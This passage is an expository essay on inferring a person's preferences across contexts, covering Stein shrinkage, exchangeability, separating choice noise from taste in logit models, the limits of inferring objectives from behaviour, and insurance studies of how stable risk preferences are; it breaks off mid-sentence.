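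Pooling can do more harm to an exceptional context when there are more contexts. If 39 of a person's contexts have a true value of $20 and one has a true value of $83, the formula roughly halves the total expected squared error, but the error in the exceptional context is about ten times what it would be without pooling. For $k$ contexts, Efron and Morris give the upper limit as about $k/4$ times the separate estimate's error, and they reduce the harm by capping how far any one estimate can move. Stein wrote in his original paper that concentrating the error in this way "may be intolerable" for some purposes. He recommended breaking up large sets of quantities before shrinking them.

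Vassend and colleagues imagine two people with the same evidence and background information. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants the smallest total error over three estimation problems, while Mr. One-at-a-Timer cares about each problem for its own sake. She should shrink her estimates, but Stein's theorem gives him no reason to shrink his. Vassend and colleagues conclude that the right estimate depends on a person's goals as well as the evidence. Giving important contexts more weight in the total doesn't remove the conflict. Lawrence Brown's result, which they cite, shows that Stein's effect survives many choices of weights, but it still concerns a weighted sum of errors.

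### The answer depends on how the observer records the data

Vassend and colleagues also discuss an example in which an analyst estimates the batting averages of 18 baseball players together with the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago. In a sample, 40 percent of the cars are foreign. The average of all 19 figures is about 27 percent, so shrinking towards the average lowers the estimate for foreign cars. But the analyst could instead have recorded that 60 percent are domestic, and shrinking would have lowered that figure too. The two lowered estimates add up to less than 100 percent. Shrinking reduces the expected total error whichever way the cars are recorded, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one way over the other.

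Separate estimates don't have this defect, and they are the most accurate estimates that stay consistent when the coding changes. But Stein's theorem shows that some other estimates have lower total error, so an observer who wants the lowest total error must accept answers that depend on the coding.

This matters for preferences because the sign of a parameter is often a convention. Suppose an observer estimates that someone prefers formal to casual wording at work by 2 units of choice noise, numbered steps to prose in recipes by 2, branded to generic goods in shops by 1, and long to short news articles by 1. Each estimate has a standard error of 1. The formula for shrinking estimates towards their average requires at least four quantities. Here the average is 1.5, and the estimates are so close together that the formula moves all four to 1.5.

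Now suppose the observer records the same taste in news as a preference for *short* over long articles, so the estimate is $-1$. The average falls to 1 and the spread is larger, so the formula moves each estimate only a sixth of the way to the average, and the estimate for news becomes $-0.67$. From the news choices alone, the predicted probability that this person picks the long article is 73 percent. Pooling raises it to 82 percent under the first coding and lowers it to 66 percent under the second.

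Shrinking towards zero avoids this problem, because zero means indifference whichever way round the observer records the choice. Units can still matter. The four values of an hour average $20, but if the observer records them as hours per dollar, their average corresponds to about $15.80 an hour.

The observer could choose the signs for a reason, for example by making the more conventional option positive in every context. That makes sense if people who are conventional at work also tend to be conventional in shops. But then this expectation is the reason to pool, and Stein's theorem adds little.

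### Exchangeability

Bayesians pool because they believe that evidence about one context is also evidence about another. Vassend and colleagues point out that someone who believes two quantities are unrelated gains nothing by estimating them together, because the expected total loss is then a sum of two separate parts, and minimising each part minimises the sum. A Bayesian would ordinarily believe that the baseball players are unrelated to the Chicago estimate, and so would ignore them when making it.

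The hierarchical model assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels of the contexts doesn't change the observer's joint probability distribution over their true values. Before seeing any data, the observer considers "$10 for groceries and $38 for family visits" exactly as likely as "$38 for groceries and $10 for family visits". The observer may be certain that the two values differ, but has no idea which is higher. Contexts can therefore be exchangeable without being similar, because exchangeability depends on the observer's ignorance about them.

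Lindley and Smith, in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, explain how this leads to a hierarchical model. By a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti, if the observer would make the same judgement about any number of further contexts, the beliefs must have the form

$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k) = \int \prod_{c=1}^{k} p(\theta_c \mid \phi)\, dQ(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the common distribution, such as $\mu$ and $\tau$, and $Q$ describes the observer's uncertainty about them. Evidence from one context changes the observer's beliefs about $\phi$, which changes the estimates for other contexts. The theorem doesn't determine the shape of the common distribution or the size of $\tau$. The model also doesn't require a person's contexts to be a random sample from a population. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* describes the belief that medical studies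 must be such a sample as a common misinterpretation.

Saunders (2026), in *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?*, gives a thought experiment that helps in deciding how much to pool. An election expert makes the same forecast for every American state, then learns from an angel that the Democrats will win every House seat in Washington. How much the expert should change the other forecasts depends on how the expert thinks the states are related, which can't be determined from the fact that the forecasts were identical.

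Similarly, suppose an observer of preferences learned for certain that someone would pay $38 to save an hour on a family visit. If this wouldn't change the observer's guess about what the person would pay to save an hour on groceries, the observer believes the contexts are independent and should not pool them. If the guess would rise all the way to $38, the observer should pool completely. Most people would probably raise it somewhat, which is partial pooling.

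Saunders notes the odd consequence that exchangeability is easier to justify the less one knows. Once the observer knows of a relevant difference, the model should include it. Lindley and Smith give the example of a field trial with control and experimental crop varieties, and suggest treating the varieties as exchangeable within each group but not between groups. An observer could similarly separate errands from social visits, so that the estimate for one social visit shrinks towards those for other social visits.

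If the difference is a matter of degree, it can enter as a predictor:

$$\theta_c = \alpha + \beta x_c + u_c$$

Here $x_c$ might be the number of other people the choice affects. Only the remainders $u_c$ have to be exchangeable, and the estimate shrinks towards $\alpha+\beta x_c$ instead of a single mean. Estimating $\beta$ usually requires data from other people. The model still doesn't cover cases where some contexts resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, as neighbouring places or successive years do.

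Exchangeable beliefs don't guarantee an improvement in every context either, but the exceptions are fairly rare if the model is right. If the observer knows $\mu$ and $\tau$, partial pooling lowers the expected squared error in a context when

$$(\theta_c-\mu)^2 < 2\tau^2+\sigma^2$$

Lindley and Smith derive a similar condition for the average error over all contexts. With $\mu$ at $20, $\tau$ at $7.40 and a standard error of $10, pooling helps wherever the true value is within about $14.50 of the mean. Under the normal model, that is 95 percent of contexts, and the share is at least 84 percent for any $\tau$ and $\sigma$. A context that the observer wrongly treated as exchangeable with the rest could easily be one where pooling doesn't help.

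### Shrinking without a reason to choose a target

Stein's theorem allows any fixed target, but *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) argues against picking one arbitrarily when an observer has no idea where the true values lie. It makes the argument with a *Star Trek* story. The *Enterprise* has drifted at random from a space station, and the crew want to send a probe closer to the station without knowing where it is. An officer says they can do this by shrinking the ship's position towards any other point. Each of the 400 crew members proposes their home planet. Mr. Spock then discovers that the planets are spread symmetrically around the ship.

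If the crew choose one of those planets at random, the probe will probably end up further from the station than the ship is. Half of the possible directions lead away from the station, and moving too far in any of the others also increases the distance. Averaged over all the planets, the shrunken position is the ship's position, so shrinking only adds random scatter.

This doesn't contradict Stein's theorem, which requires a target chosen independently of the data. The planets are centred on the ship, whose position is the data. *A Tribute to Charles Stein* (2012) describes the paper as a cautionary tale about relaxing this requirement. Perlman and Chaudhuri go further, concluding that nobody should shrink without reliable prior information. They cite an earlier objection by George Barnard, who said that someone with no reason to prefer any target is like Buridan's ass, the donkey with no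 reason to move towards either of two equal bales of hay. He thought that if a problem really looks the same from every starting point, the separate estimates are the right ones.

Vassend and colleagues reply that the problem in the story comes from a target that varies widely from one dataset to the next. A target only has to be stable enough that shrinking towards it reduces the variance of the estimates. The average of the estimates also depends on the data, but shrinking towards it lowers the expected total error when there are at least four quantities. They also argue that someone who wants the smallest total error should shrink even without prior information, because the expected gain is always positive.

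This reply seems mathematically right, since a fixed target is safe even if the choice was arbitrary. But the gain from an arbitrary target is usually tiny, as with the $1,000 hour, so an analyst who can't choose a target, like Barnard's donkey, loses very little by leaving the estimates unpooled. The warning is more useful for an analyst who decides which contexts belong together after looking at the estimates, because Stein's guarantee doesn't cover targets chosen that way.

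### Which errors should count?

Total squared error suits an observer who cares about average performance over many contexts. A shop that makes thousands of recommendations, for example, can accept a few worse ones in return for many better ones. The total is also arguably suitable whenever all the contexts belong to one person, because the gains and losses then seem to fall on the same individual. Pooling across people gives some of them larger errors so that others can have smaller ones.

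However, contexts often involve separate decisions that affect different people. Suppose an assistant learns from someone's groceries and commuting that they won't pay much to save time, and books a slow train for a family visit. Their relatives lose part of the visit, and more accurate grocery choices don't compensate them. The traveller might not think the exchange is fair either. Here the observer should judge the error in each context separately, and be especially careful where a mistake would do serious harm. Stein's theorem does not justify pooling under that standard. Stein also noted that if the loss is the largest single error, little or no improvement over the separate estimates may be possible.

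An observer with exchangeable beliefs about the contexts has a reason to pool. Under those beliefs, the posterior mean minimises expected squared error in each context as well as in total, so the observer doesn't have to choose between the two. The contexts need not be alike, but the observer needs a reason to think that what a person wants in one context is informative about what they want in another.

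## Does different behaviour in two contexts mean different objectives?

An observer who pools evidence needs to know how much a person's objectives differ between contexts, but can only see how much their choices differ. Suppose someone can pay $10 extra for a train that arrives an hour earlier, and does so on 73 percent of commutes and 88 percent of family visits. An hour may be worth more to them on family visits, but it could also be worth exactly $20 in both contexts, with something else causing the difference in their choices.

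### Other reasons for choosing differently

The person's *beliefs* may differ. If they think the slow weekend train usually runs late, they expect the fast one to save more than an hour. Their *constraints* may differ. A commuter who has used up this month's travel money can't buy the faster ticket, whatever an hour is worth to them. The *available options* may also differ. If a cheap express bus runs on the commuting route, they would use it for some journeys they would otherwise make by fast train.

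The website for long journeys might list travel times while the ticket machine at the local station shows only fares, which would draw the person's *attention* to price when they commute. They might also make a systematic *error*, such as pressing the button for the slow train out of habit. Or they might buy commuting tickets half asleep, which would add *choice noise* without favouring either train. Insurance data raise the same difficulty. A household may buy more cover for its house than for its car only because it overestimates the risk of a burst pipe.

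These effects can be large. Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2000), in *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses*, describe a comparison from environmental economics in which asking people what they would pay gave a value more than 20 times as high as asking them to choose between alternatives. The researchers who made the comparison thought people had probably ignored the available substitutes when asked what they would pay.

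Attention is especially hard to separate from preference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Someone who picks each of two savings accounts half the time may be indifferent between them, or may not have noticed that one charges a large fee. The standard choice model treats both cases as indifference.

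### Taste and noise

Choice noise creates a problem in the logit model even if beliefs, options and everything else are the same. With two attributes, the model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \lambda\,(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{s}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of taking the fast train, $x_1$ is the number of hours it saves and $x_2$ is the extra fare in dollars. The taste weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ describe the objective, and the *scale* $\lambda$ is the inverse of the choice noise $s$. Choices depend only on values relative to noise, so they identify only the products $\lambda\beta_1$ and $\lambda\beta_2$. Observing more choices therefore cannot separate scale from taste.

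In the train example, let $\beta_1$ be 20 and $\beta_2$ be $-1$ in both contexts, so that an hour is always worth $20. If $s$ is $10 for commuting, the estimated coefficients are 2 per hour and $-0.1$ per dollar. If $s$ is $5 for family visits, they are 4 and $-0.2$. Both coefficients have doubled, but their ratio still gives $20 an hour. An observer who compared the coefficients directly would wrongly conclude that the person cares twice as much about time when visiting family.

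The table compares this with a real difference in taste.

| Extra fare | Commuting, hour worth $20 | Family visits, hour worth $20, half the noise | Family visits, hour worth $30, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| $20 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| $30 | 27% | 12% | 50% |

An observer who saw only a $10 difference in fares could not tell the last two columns apart, but the columns differ at other fares. Less noise moves the probabilities away from 50 percent without changing the fare at which the person is indifferent, while a change in taste changes that fare.

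Observers should therefore compare and pool ratios, such as the value of an hour, rather than raw coefficients. Shrinking raw coefficients from contexts with different noise towards a common mean treats the difference in noise as between-context variance. However, ratios require at least two attributes, and user5's choices between numbered steps and prose involved only one. If user5 picked numbered steps less consistently for travel plans than for recipes, the cause could be a weaker preference or more noise.

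Noisy choices also need not be careless. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in the economic version of the model, people always choose the option they like best, and their choices look random because they respond to things the analyst can't observe. On this reading, choices may be noisier in one context because the analyst's description of the options leaves out more of what the person cares about.

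Some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in tastes is variation in noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes this view and, on ten data sets, compares models that include variation in noise with models that don't. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, report a warning that even a model with both kinds of variation may fail to separate them.

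Taking ratios solves the problem only if the noise is the same for every choice within a context. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The person usually picks the better option in each pair, but the difference between the second and third is easy to see, so the log odds for that pair are five times as large as for the other two pairs. A logit model fitted to these choices ranks the second option above the best one because the person picks the second over the worst so consistently, even though it usually loses to the best.

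### The Swait–Louviere test

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of whether two sets of choices reflect the same tastes, allowing the noise to differ between them. It uses the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model fits the data better.

1. Fit a separate logit model to each context, with $K$ coefficients each, and add the two log-likelihoods to get $L_{\text{separate}}$.
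2. Fit both contexts together with the same $K$ taste weights, but let the second context have its own scale. In practice this means multiplying all the coefficients by one free number. Call the log-likelihood $L_{\text{joint}}$.
3. Calculate $2(L_{\text{separate}} - L_{\text{joint}})$. If the tastes are the same, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. If it is too large, reject the hypothesis of common tastes and stop.
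4. Otherwise, fit both contexts again with the same scale as well as the same taste weights, to get $L_{\text{equal}}$. Compare $2(L_{\text{joint}} - L_{\text{equal}})$ with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom to test whether the noise is also the same.

The order matters. An analyst who tested for equal coefficients right away would reject common tastes whenever the noise differed enough.

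Davis and colleagues apply this kind of test to a survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile. Respondents saw lists of four reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas and picked the most and least important reason from each list. Separate models of the two kinds of choice had log-likelihoods of $-465.17$ and $-386.88$, which sum to $-852.05$. The joint model with a free scale reached $-855.25$. The test statistic is 6.4, below the 5 percent threshold of 11.07 for six coefficients, so the test does not reject common tastes. Requiring equal noise lowers the log-likelihood to $-863.46$ and gives a statistic of 16.4, above the threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects equal noise. These results suggest that the fishers had the same preferences in both tasks but were about 2.7 times as noisy when picking the least important reason.

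This is less convincing once the analysis lets the noise differ between groups of respondents. When Davis and colleagues did this, the choices of the least important reason contained no useful information for three quarters of the sample, which is the main reason they were compatible with the other choices. Almost any other choices would have been compatible with them too.

This is a general weakness of a free scale. In another example, Davis and colleagues picked out 68 of 318 survey respondents who seemed to be choosing at random. The test did not reject the hypothesis that these respondents had the same tastes as the other 250, because the joint model could multiply the 68 respondents' coefficients by 0.00000002. In a simulation, one group of 5,000 cared about four attributes and another group of 5,000 ignored two of them. The test statistic was 0.02, far below the threshold of 7.81, because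 the second group chose so erratically that weak concern for the two attributes was hard to distinguish from none.

Failing to reject common tastes is therefore weak evidence for them when one context is very noisy. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's coefficients separately after rescaling, along with the scale itself. It would also help an observer of one person to report a confidence interval for each ratio in each context. If the interval for the value of an hour runs from $5 to $90 on family visits, the test provides very little evidence that the person values time the same way in both contexts.

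Conlon and colleagues report that most earlier studies comparing different sets of choices did not reject common preferences after correcting for scale. In their own study, members of a Dutch consumer panel both rated yoghurts and chose between them. Tastes in the two tasks were strongly correlated across people but differed significantly. This supports partial pooling, because the ratings provide information about the choices but are not interchangeable with them.

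### Combining purchases with survey choices

Researchers have used the free scale most often to combine *revealed preferences* (real choices, such as purchases) with *stated preferences* (answers to hypothetical questions). The two contexts have different stakes, and each can offset weaknesses in the other. In *Reality Check* (2008), Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg point out that if every minivan with a navigation system also has a rear-view camera, sales can't show which feature buyers want. A survey can offer the features separately, but people may claim to value green technology and then ignore it when they buy.

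The usual pooled model gives an option with attributes $x_j$ and price $p_j$ the value

$$u_j = \lambda_m(\beta' x_j - p_j) + \varepsilon_j$$

where $m$ stands for the market or the survey. Each source has its own scale $\lambda_m$, but they share $\beta$, the amounts that people would pay for the attributes. Attributes that appear in only one source get their own weights. This is complete pooling of tastes with no pooling of noise.

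Feit and colleagues use a hierarchical version when the buyers and survey respondents are different people. They assume that people with the same characteristics have the same average tastes in both sources, while individuals vary around that average. For minivans, this model predicted held-out purchases better than one based on the survey alone.

In *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018) tested when such pooling works. They simulated 1,000 purchases and 1,500 survey choices in each run, so they knew what buyers would pay for an attribute in the market. In some simulations, people in the survey would pay half or twice as much for it as buyers in the market. In others, the purchases depended on something the analyst couldn't see, such as a car's styling, which also raised the car's price. Buyers who pay more for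 good styling then seem not to mind high prices, so the analyst overestimates what they would pay for everything else.

The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times. The last two columns show how often the test rejected pooling when each purchase came from a different set of products and when all 1,000 purchases came from the same set.

| Amount people would pay in the survey | Hidden styling raises price | Pooled estimate | Rejected, many sets | Rejected, one set |
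|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the market amount | No | Too low | 100% | 88% |
| Same | No | Right on average | 11% | 81% |
| Twice the market amount | No | Too high | 100% | 92% |
| Half the market amount | Yes | Closer than either source alone | 100% | 97% |
| Same | Yes | Closer than purchases alone | 100% | 85% |
| Twice the market amount | Yes | Too high, like both sources | 12% | 80% |

Pooling clearly helps in the second row, where both sources reflect the same tastes and neither is biased. It helps most when the purchases all come from one set of products, because little can be learned from those purchases alone. But the test is also least reliable in this case. It was designed to reject wrongly 10 percent of the time, and it did so 81 percent of the time. The test assumes that each purchase is independent evidence, which is false here because the unseen styling is the same in every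 purchase. More purchases from the same set don't fix this. An observer of one person could easily have the same problem if that person always shops from the same shelf.

In the last row, the test fails in the opposite direction. Both sources overstate the true amount by a similar margin, so they agree with each other and the test usually accepts pooling. A hierarchical model would not help either, because it would estimate a low between-context variance from this agreement and shrink both estimates towards a wrong value.

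The fourth and fifth rows show that the test can also reject pooling when pooling reduces error. In the fourth, opposite biases partly cancel out, but an analyst with real data could not know that. In the fifth, using the survey alone would have given estimates that were right on average. Helveston and colleagues conclude that if either source is biased, pooling is unlikely to improve the estimates. They advise analysts to consider how the data arose before relying on the test. Of the 29 earlier pooling studies they reviewed, only one had considered hidden attributes in the purchase data.

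They also recommend checking how much each source contributes, since a pooled estimate depends on the information in each source, not just the number of choices. For each parameter, they measure the survey's share of the total Fisher information, which describes how precisely the data determine that parameter. In one simulation, increasing the number of survey choices from 750 to 3,000 raised the survey's share from 41 to 81 percent and moved the pooled estimate towards the survey's.

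### Behaviour does not determine objectives

All these methods assume that choices follow the logit model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without some assumption about how preferences lead to choices, we can't infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even if we favour simpler explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, so more data could not help.

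Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with a person who wants nothing and acts mechanically, one who wants to do exactly what they do, and one who wants the opposite and always fails.

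Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among the many explanations of a person's behaviour by preferring simple ones, as scientists usually do. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. The degenerate explanations are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any sensible explanation $(p, R)$ also has a counterpart $(-p, -R)$, in which the person has the opposite reward function but acts against it. The counterpart adds only two minus signs, so it's about as simple as the original. The further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones rests on informal arguments, such as the amount of detail needed to describe human biases.

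The result means that any pattern of choices across contexts is compatible with a single objective and also with many. If user5 chooses numbered steps for recipes and prose for study tips, user5 may want different things in the two contexts, or may always want numbered steps and choose prose for study tips by mistake. The observer can't tell which is true without some view of what counts as a mistake.

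A modest assumption about rationality rules out the possibility that people always do the opposite of what they want, but it doesn't resolve less extreme cases. For example, someone may say every evening that they want to exercise, and then not exercise. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post on preference inference, observes that an AI system could reasonably conclude that either the stated or the revealed preference is the true one, depending on its model of human rationality.

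### Assumptions and data that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, which can't come from behaviour alone. People make these assumptions all the time when they judge one another, and often agree. The logit model, for example, assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. Economists often also assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which lets them attribute the remaining differences in behaviour to preferences. This would be a poor assumption for the commuter who wrongly thinks the weekend train is always late.

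Evidence about how a person decides can also help tell objectives apart. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she may want Bob to win, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two objectives are opposites, but combined with these beliefs they lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, given some assumption about what those calculations mean. An observer could also do so by watching her play when she already knew Bob's hand, provided she acts sensibly on what she knows.

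Response times are a more practical way to observe the decision process. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so timing gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. The task involved correct answers rather than preferences, and slow responses can have other causes, so the method needs testing on preferences before an observer relies on it.

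Judgements of single options can help separate strength of preference from noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that estimates both the average value of a response and how much that value varies. Comparisons alone can't identify both, because multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Adding judgements of whether each response's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds makes both identifiable. To use this across contexts, the observer would have to assume that the person's thresholds stay the same, but someone might have a stricter standard for "good" medical advice than for a "good" recipe.

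More of the same observations can't distinguish two explanations that predict identical records. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a simple version of this result, showing that if two possible worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. Reliable statements of preference, well-founded restrictions on what is possible, or interventions can distinguish the worlds. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes a related case for active interventions when the observer can't identify a person's biases from behaviour.

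The observer can intervene to test the other explanations one at a time. For the train journeys, the observer could show travel times on both booking screens, correct any false beliefs about delays, and offer the same range of fares in both contexts. If the choices then become similar, the original difference is poor evidence of different objectives. If the person would still pay $30 to save an hour on family visits but only $20 when commuting, separate objectives become more plausible.

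The observer could also ask the person which influences on their choices they would reject, as *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests. Someone might say that they don't want habit to decide which ticket they buy, but do want to spend more when family are waiting. That would be a reason to treat the difference due to habit as an error and the difference due to family as part of their objective. However, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as minor as question order, so the observer should ask more than once and in different ways.

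## How far do people's preferences carry over between contexts?

A preference can carry over in two senses. Its *level* may be the same in both contexts, or the person may keep the same *rank* relative to other people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla would pay $10, $20 and $30 to save an hour of commuting, and $25, $35 and $45 to save an hour of travel to see family. All three would pay $15 more for the family visit, so their levels change but their ranks stay the same.

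If only ranks carry over, an observer needs other people's choices as well as Ann's commuting choices to predict what she would pay on a family visit.

### Six decisions by Alcoa employees

Einav and colleagues compared the ranks of 12,752 Alcoa employees across six decisions. Five were insurance choices, covering health, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. Employees had to make these choices afresh in 2004, when Alcoa introduced new health, drug and dental plans and changed the prices of its disability cover. Within each type of insurance, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept. Family health plans, for example, ranged from a $3,000 deductible (the amount an employee pays before the insurer pays anything) to none. The sixth decision was how much of their retirement contributions to put into two nearly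 risk-free funds.

The researchers ordered the options from riskiest to safest, which let them compare ranks without assuming anything about the shape of anyone's utility function. The correlations in the table are adjusted for differences in the prices employees faced.

| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.45 | | | | |
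| Dental | 0.24 | 0.27 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.60 | |
| Safe retirement funds | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The average correlation is 0.19. Some of this could reflect illness rather than caution, since someone in poor health has reason to want several kinds of cover. When the researchers controlled for both predicted and actual claims, the average fell only to 0.16, but the correlations between retirement funds and disability cover fell to zero.

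A correlation of 0.19 may understate how consistent people are, because choices from insurance menus can be weakly correlated even if each person is equally cautious in every decision. Suppose 100 employees have the same order of caution everywhere. If one kind of cover is so cheap that only the least cautious person declines it, and another is so expensive that only the most cautious person buys it, the correlation between the two choices is 0.01.

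For a fairer comparison, Einav and colleagues simulated employees who each had one fixed degree of risk aversion and chose disability cover from Alcoa's menus. The simulated correlation between short-term and long-term cover was between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on how closely the two risks were related. Among real employees it was 0.60, at least as high as perfectly stable preferences would produce in this model. That suggests an observer could pool almost all the evidence about preferences from the two kinds of disability cover.

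But real employees were more consistent than the simulated ones, so something other than risk aversion may have contributed. They made all five insurance choices on the same worksheet, and someone who ticks the most generous option on every line will look consistently cautious. The results changed little when the researchers excluded the roughly 11 percent of employees whose choices all matched the defaults, but this doesn't rule out other form-filling habits.

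By contrast, caution about disability seems to carry over only weakly to retirement savings. In the simulation, the correlation between an employee's choice of short-term disability cover and their risk aversion was 0.14. In the real data, the correlation between that choice and safe investments was 0.03. If the investments were a perfect measure of caution about investing, the true correlation between the two kinds of caution would be very roughly 0.2, so caution about disability would explain only about 4 percent of the variation in caution about investing. Outdated investment choices don't seem to explain the weak link, because it was no stronger among new hires, who had to make all six decisions recently.

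The researchers also compared how well a person's other five decisions and a detailed set of demographic variables predicted each choice. The other decisions explained 23 percent of the variation in health cover, while demographics explained 4 percent. Without drug cover, the most closely related choice, the 23 percent fell to 8. For every kind of insurance, the other decisions explained at least four times as much as demographics. For retirement funds, however, demographics explained about ten times as much as insurance choices, which explained only 0.4 percent.

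The link between health cover and investment choices was stronger among employees who were older, had higher wages or had worked at Alcoa for longer, and among those who rebalanced their portfolios and didn't put retirement money into Alcoa shares. Einav and colleagues think it equally plausible that these employees have more general preferences or that they make fewer mistakes in turning their preferences into choices. If the other employees just make more mistakes, their objectives may carry over just as well, and an observer needs more choices from them. But if their objectives differ between insurance and investing, more insurance choices won't help the observer learn what they want from investing.

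### Levels, ranks and stakes in household insurance

In 2011, Barseghyan and colleagues used the deductibles that households chose for car and home insurance to test whether each household had the same level of risk aversion in both contexts. This required a full model of the choice, so they assumed that households know their true chances of making a claim and maximise expected utility, and that claims arrive at random at a rate specific to each household and type of cover. Under these assumptions, they rejected the hypothesis of equal risk aversion. Many households appeared more risk averse when insuring their homes than their cars. The result held under several changes to the assumptions.

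This is compatible with the Alcoa results. If every household were twice as risk averse about its house as about its car, Barseghyan and colleagues would reject equal levels, while a study of ranks would find that the ordering of households was perfectly stable. An observer who assumed the same risk aversion for a household's home policy as for its car policy would recommend too little home cover, but could still learn a lot from the car policy after estimating the typical difference between the two.

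In the published version of their study, Einav and colleagues also used a model that separates the two questions. It gave each of the six decisions its own level of risk aversion, shared by all employees. For just over 30 percent of employees, a single degree of caution relative to their colleagues could explain all six choices. So most people were not consistent across all six decisions even when the levels could differ, although one mistaken choice is enough to make someone inconsistent by this measure. An average correlation can therefore hide large differences between people, and pooling everyone's evidence to the same degree will probably pool too little for some people and too much for others.

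Ranks aren't always stable within insurance either. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, looked at households' deductibles for three kinds of property insurance and their limits for two kinds of liability insurance. A liability limit is the most the insurer will pay if the household harms someone else, so it typically involves far more money than a deductible. The households' ranks were stable across contexts with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across contexts with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain the instability.

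"Insurance" may therefore be too broad a context for an observer to use. Someone's choice of a $250 deductible on their car is some evidence of the deductible they would want on their house, but perhaps little evidence of how much they would pay for protection against a ruinous lawsuit.

It's unclear whether the size of the stakes also explains the weak link between insurance and retirement savings at Alcoa, because the yearly stakes were similar. For an average employee, moving a year's contributions from the safe funds to the risky ones changed the result by an amount with a standard deviation of about $500. The corresponding figure for moving from the most to the least generous plan was about $1,050 for health, $830 for short-term disability and $400 for long-term disability. Employees may instead have been thinking about their whole retirement balance, decades ahead, or may see investing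 as a different kind of decision.

Some researchers assume that preferences are stable across contexts instead of testing it, because the assumption lets them infer more from each person's data. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, used households' deductible choices in three lines of insurance. Their model includes expected utility and several alternatives to it. A single deductible choice narrows a household's risk preferences only to a range. If the same preferences must explain all three choices, they must lie where the three ranges overlap, which is usually a smaller region.

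Suppose one choice places a household's risk aversion between 2 and 6, and a choice in another context places it between 5 and 9. If we assume risk aversion is the same in both contexts, it must be between 5 and 6. But if it is really 3 in the first context and 8 in the second, that range is wrong for both. Assuming a single value across contexts is called complete pooling. It is most tempting when there is little evidence from each context, which is also when the observer is least able to check the assumption.

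### Risk taking in different areas of life

Insurance choices all concern money, but psychologists have also asked whether people who take risks with money take them with their health, relationships and leisure. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, developed a questionnaire in which respondents rate how likely they would be to do various risky things. It covers five kinds of decisions: financial (with investing and gambling treated separately), health and safety, recreational, ethical and social.

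*A domain-specific risk-attitude scale* found that people's willingness to take risks differed between areas of life. Based on regressions, it attributed the differences to how risky and how beneficial people thought the activities were, not to a change in their attitude towards risk. Someone who skydives but won't buy shares may think that skydiving is fairly safe and great fun, and that the stock market is neither. They could still be willing to accept the same amount of perceived risk for a given benefit in both cases.

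If people's attitude to perceived risk is stable across contexts but their perceptions of risk vary, an observer should share the estimate of attitude between contexts and estimate the perceptions separately in each. The observer could ask "How dangerous do you think this is?" in the new context and combine the answer with the attitude revealed by the person's earlier choices. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, took a step in this direction. They used a shortened questionnaire and a multilevel (hierarchical) model to relate people's risk taking to their perception of risk in each of five areas.

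Answers to questionnaires may differ from behaviour, however. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, each of whom spent a day completing them. The measures were of three types:

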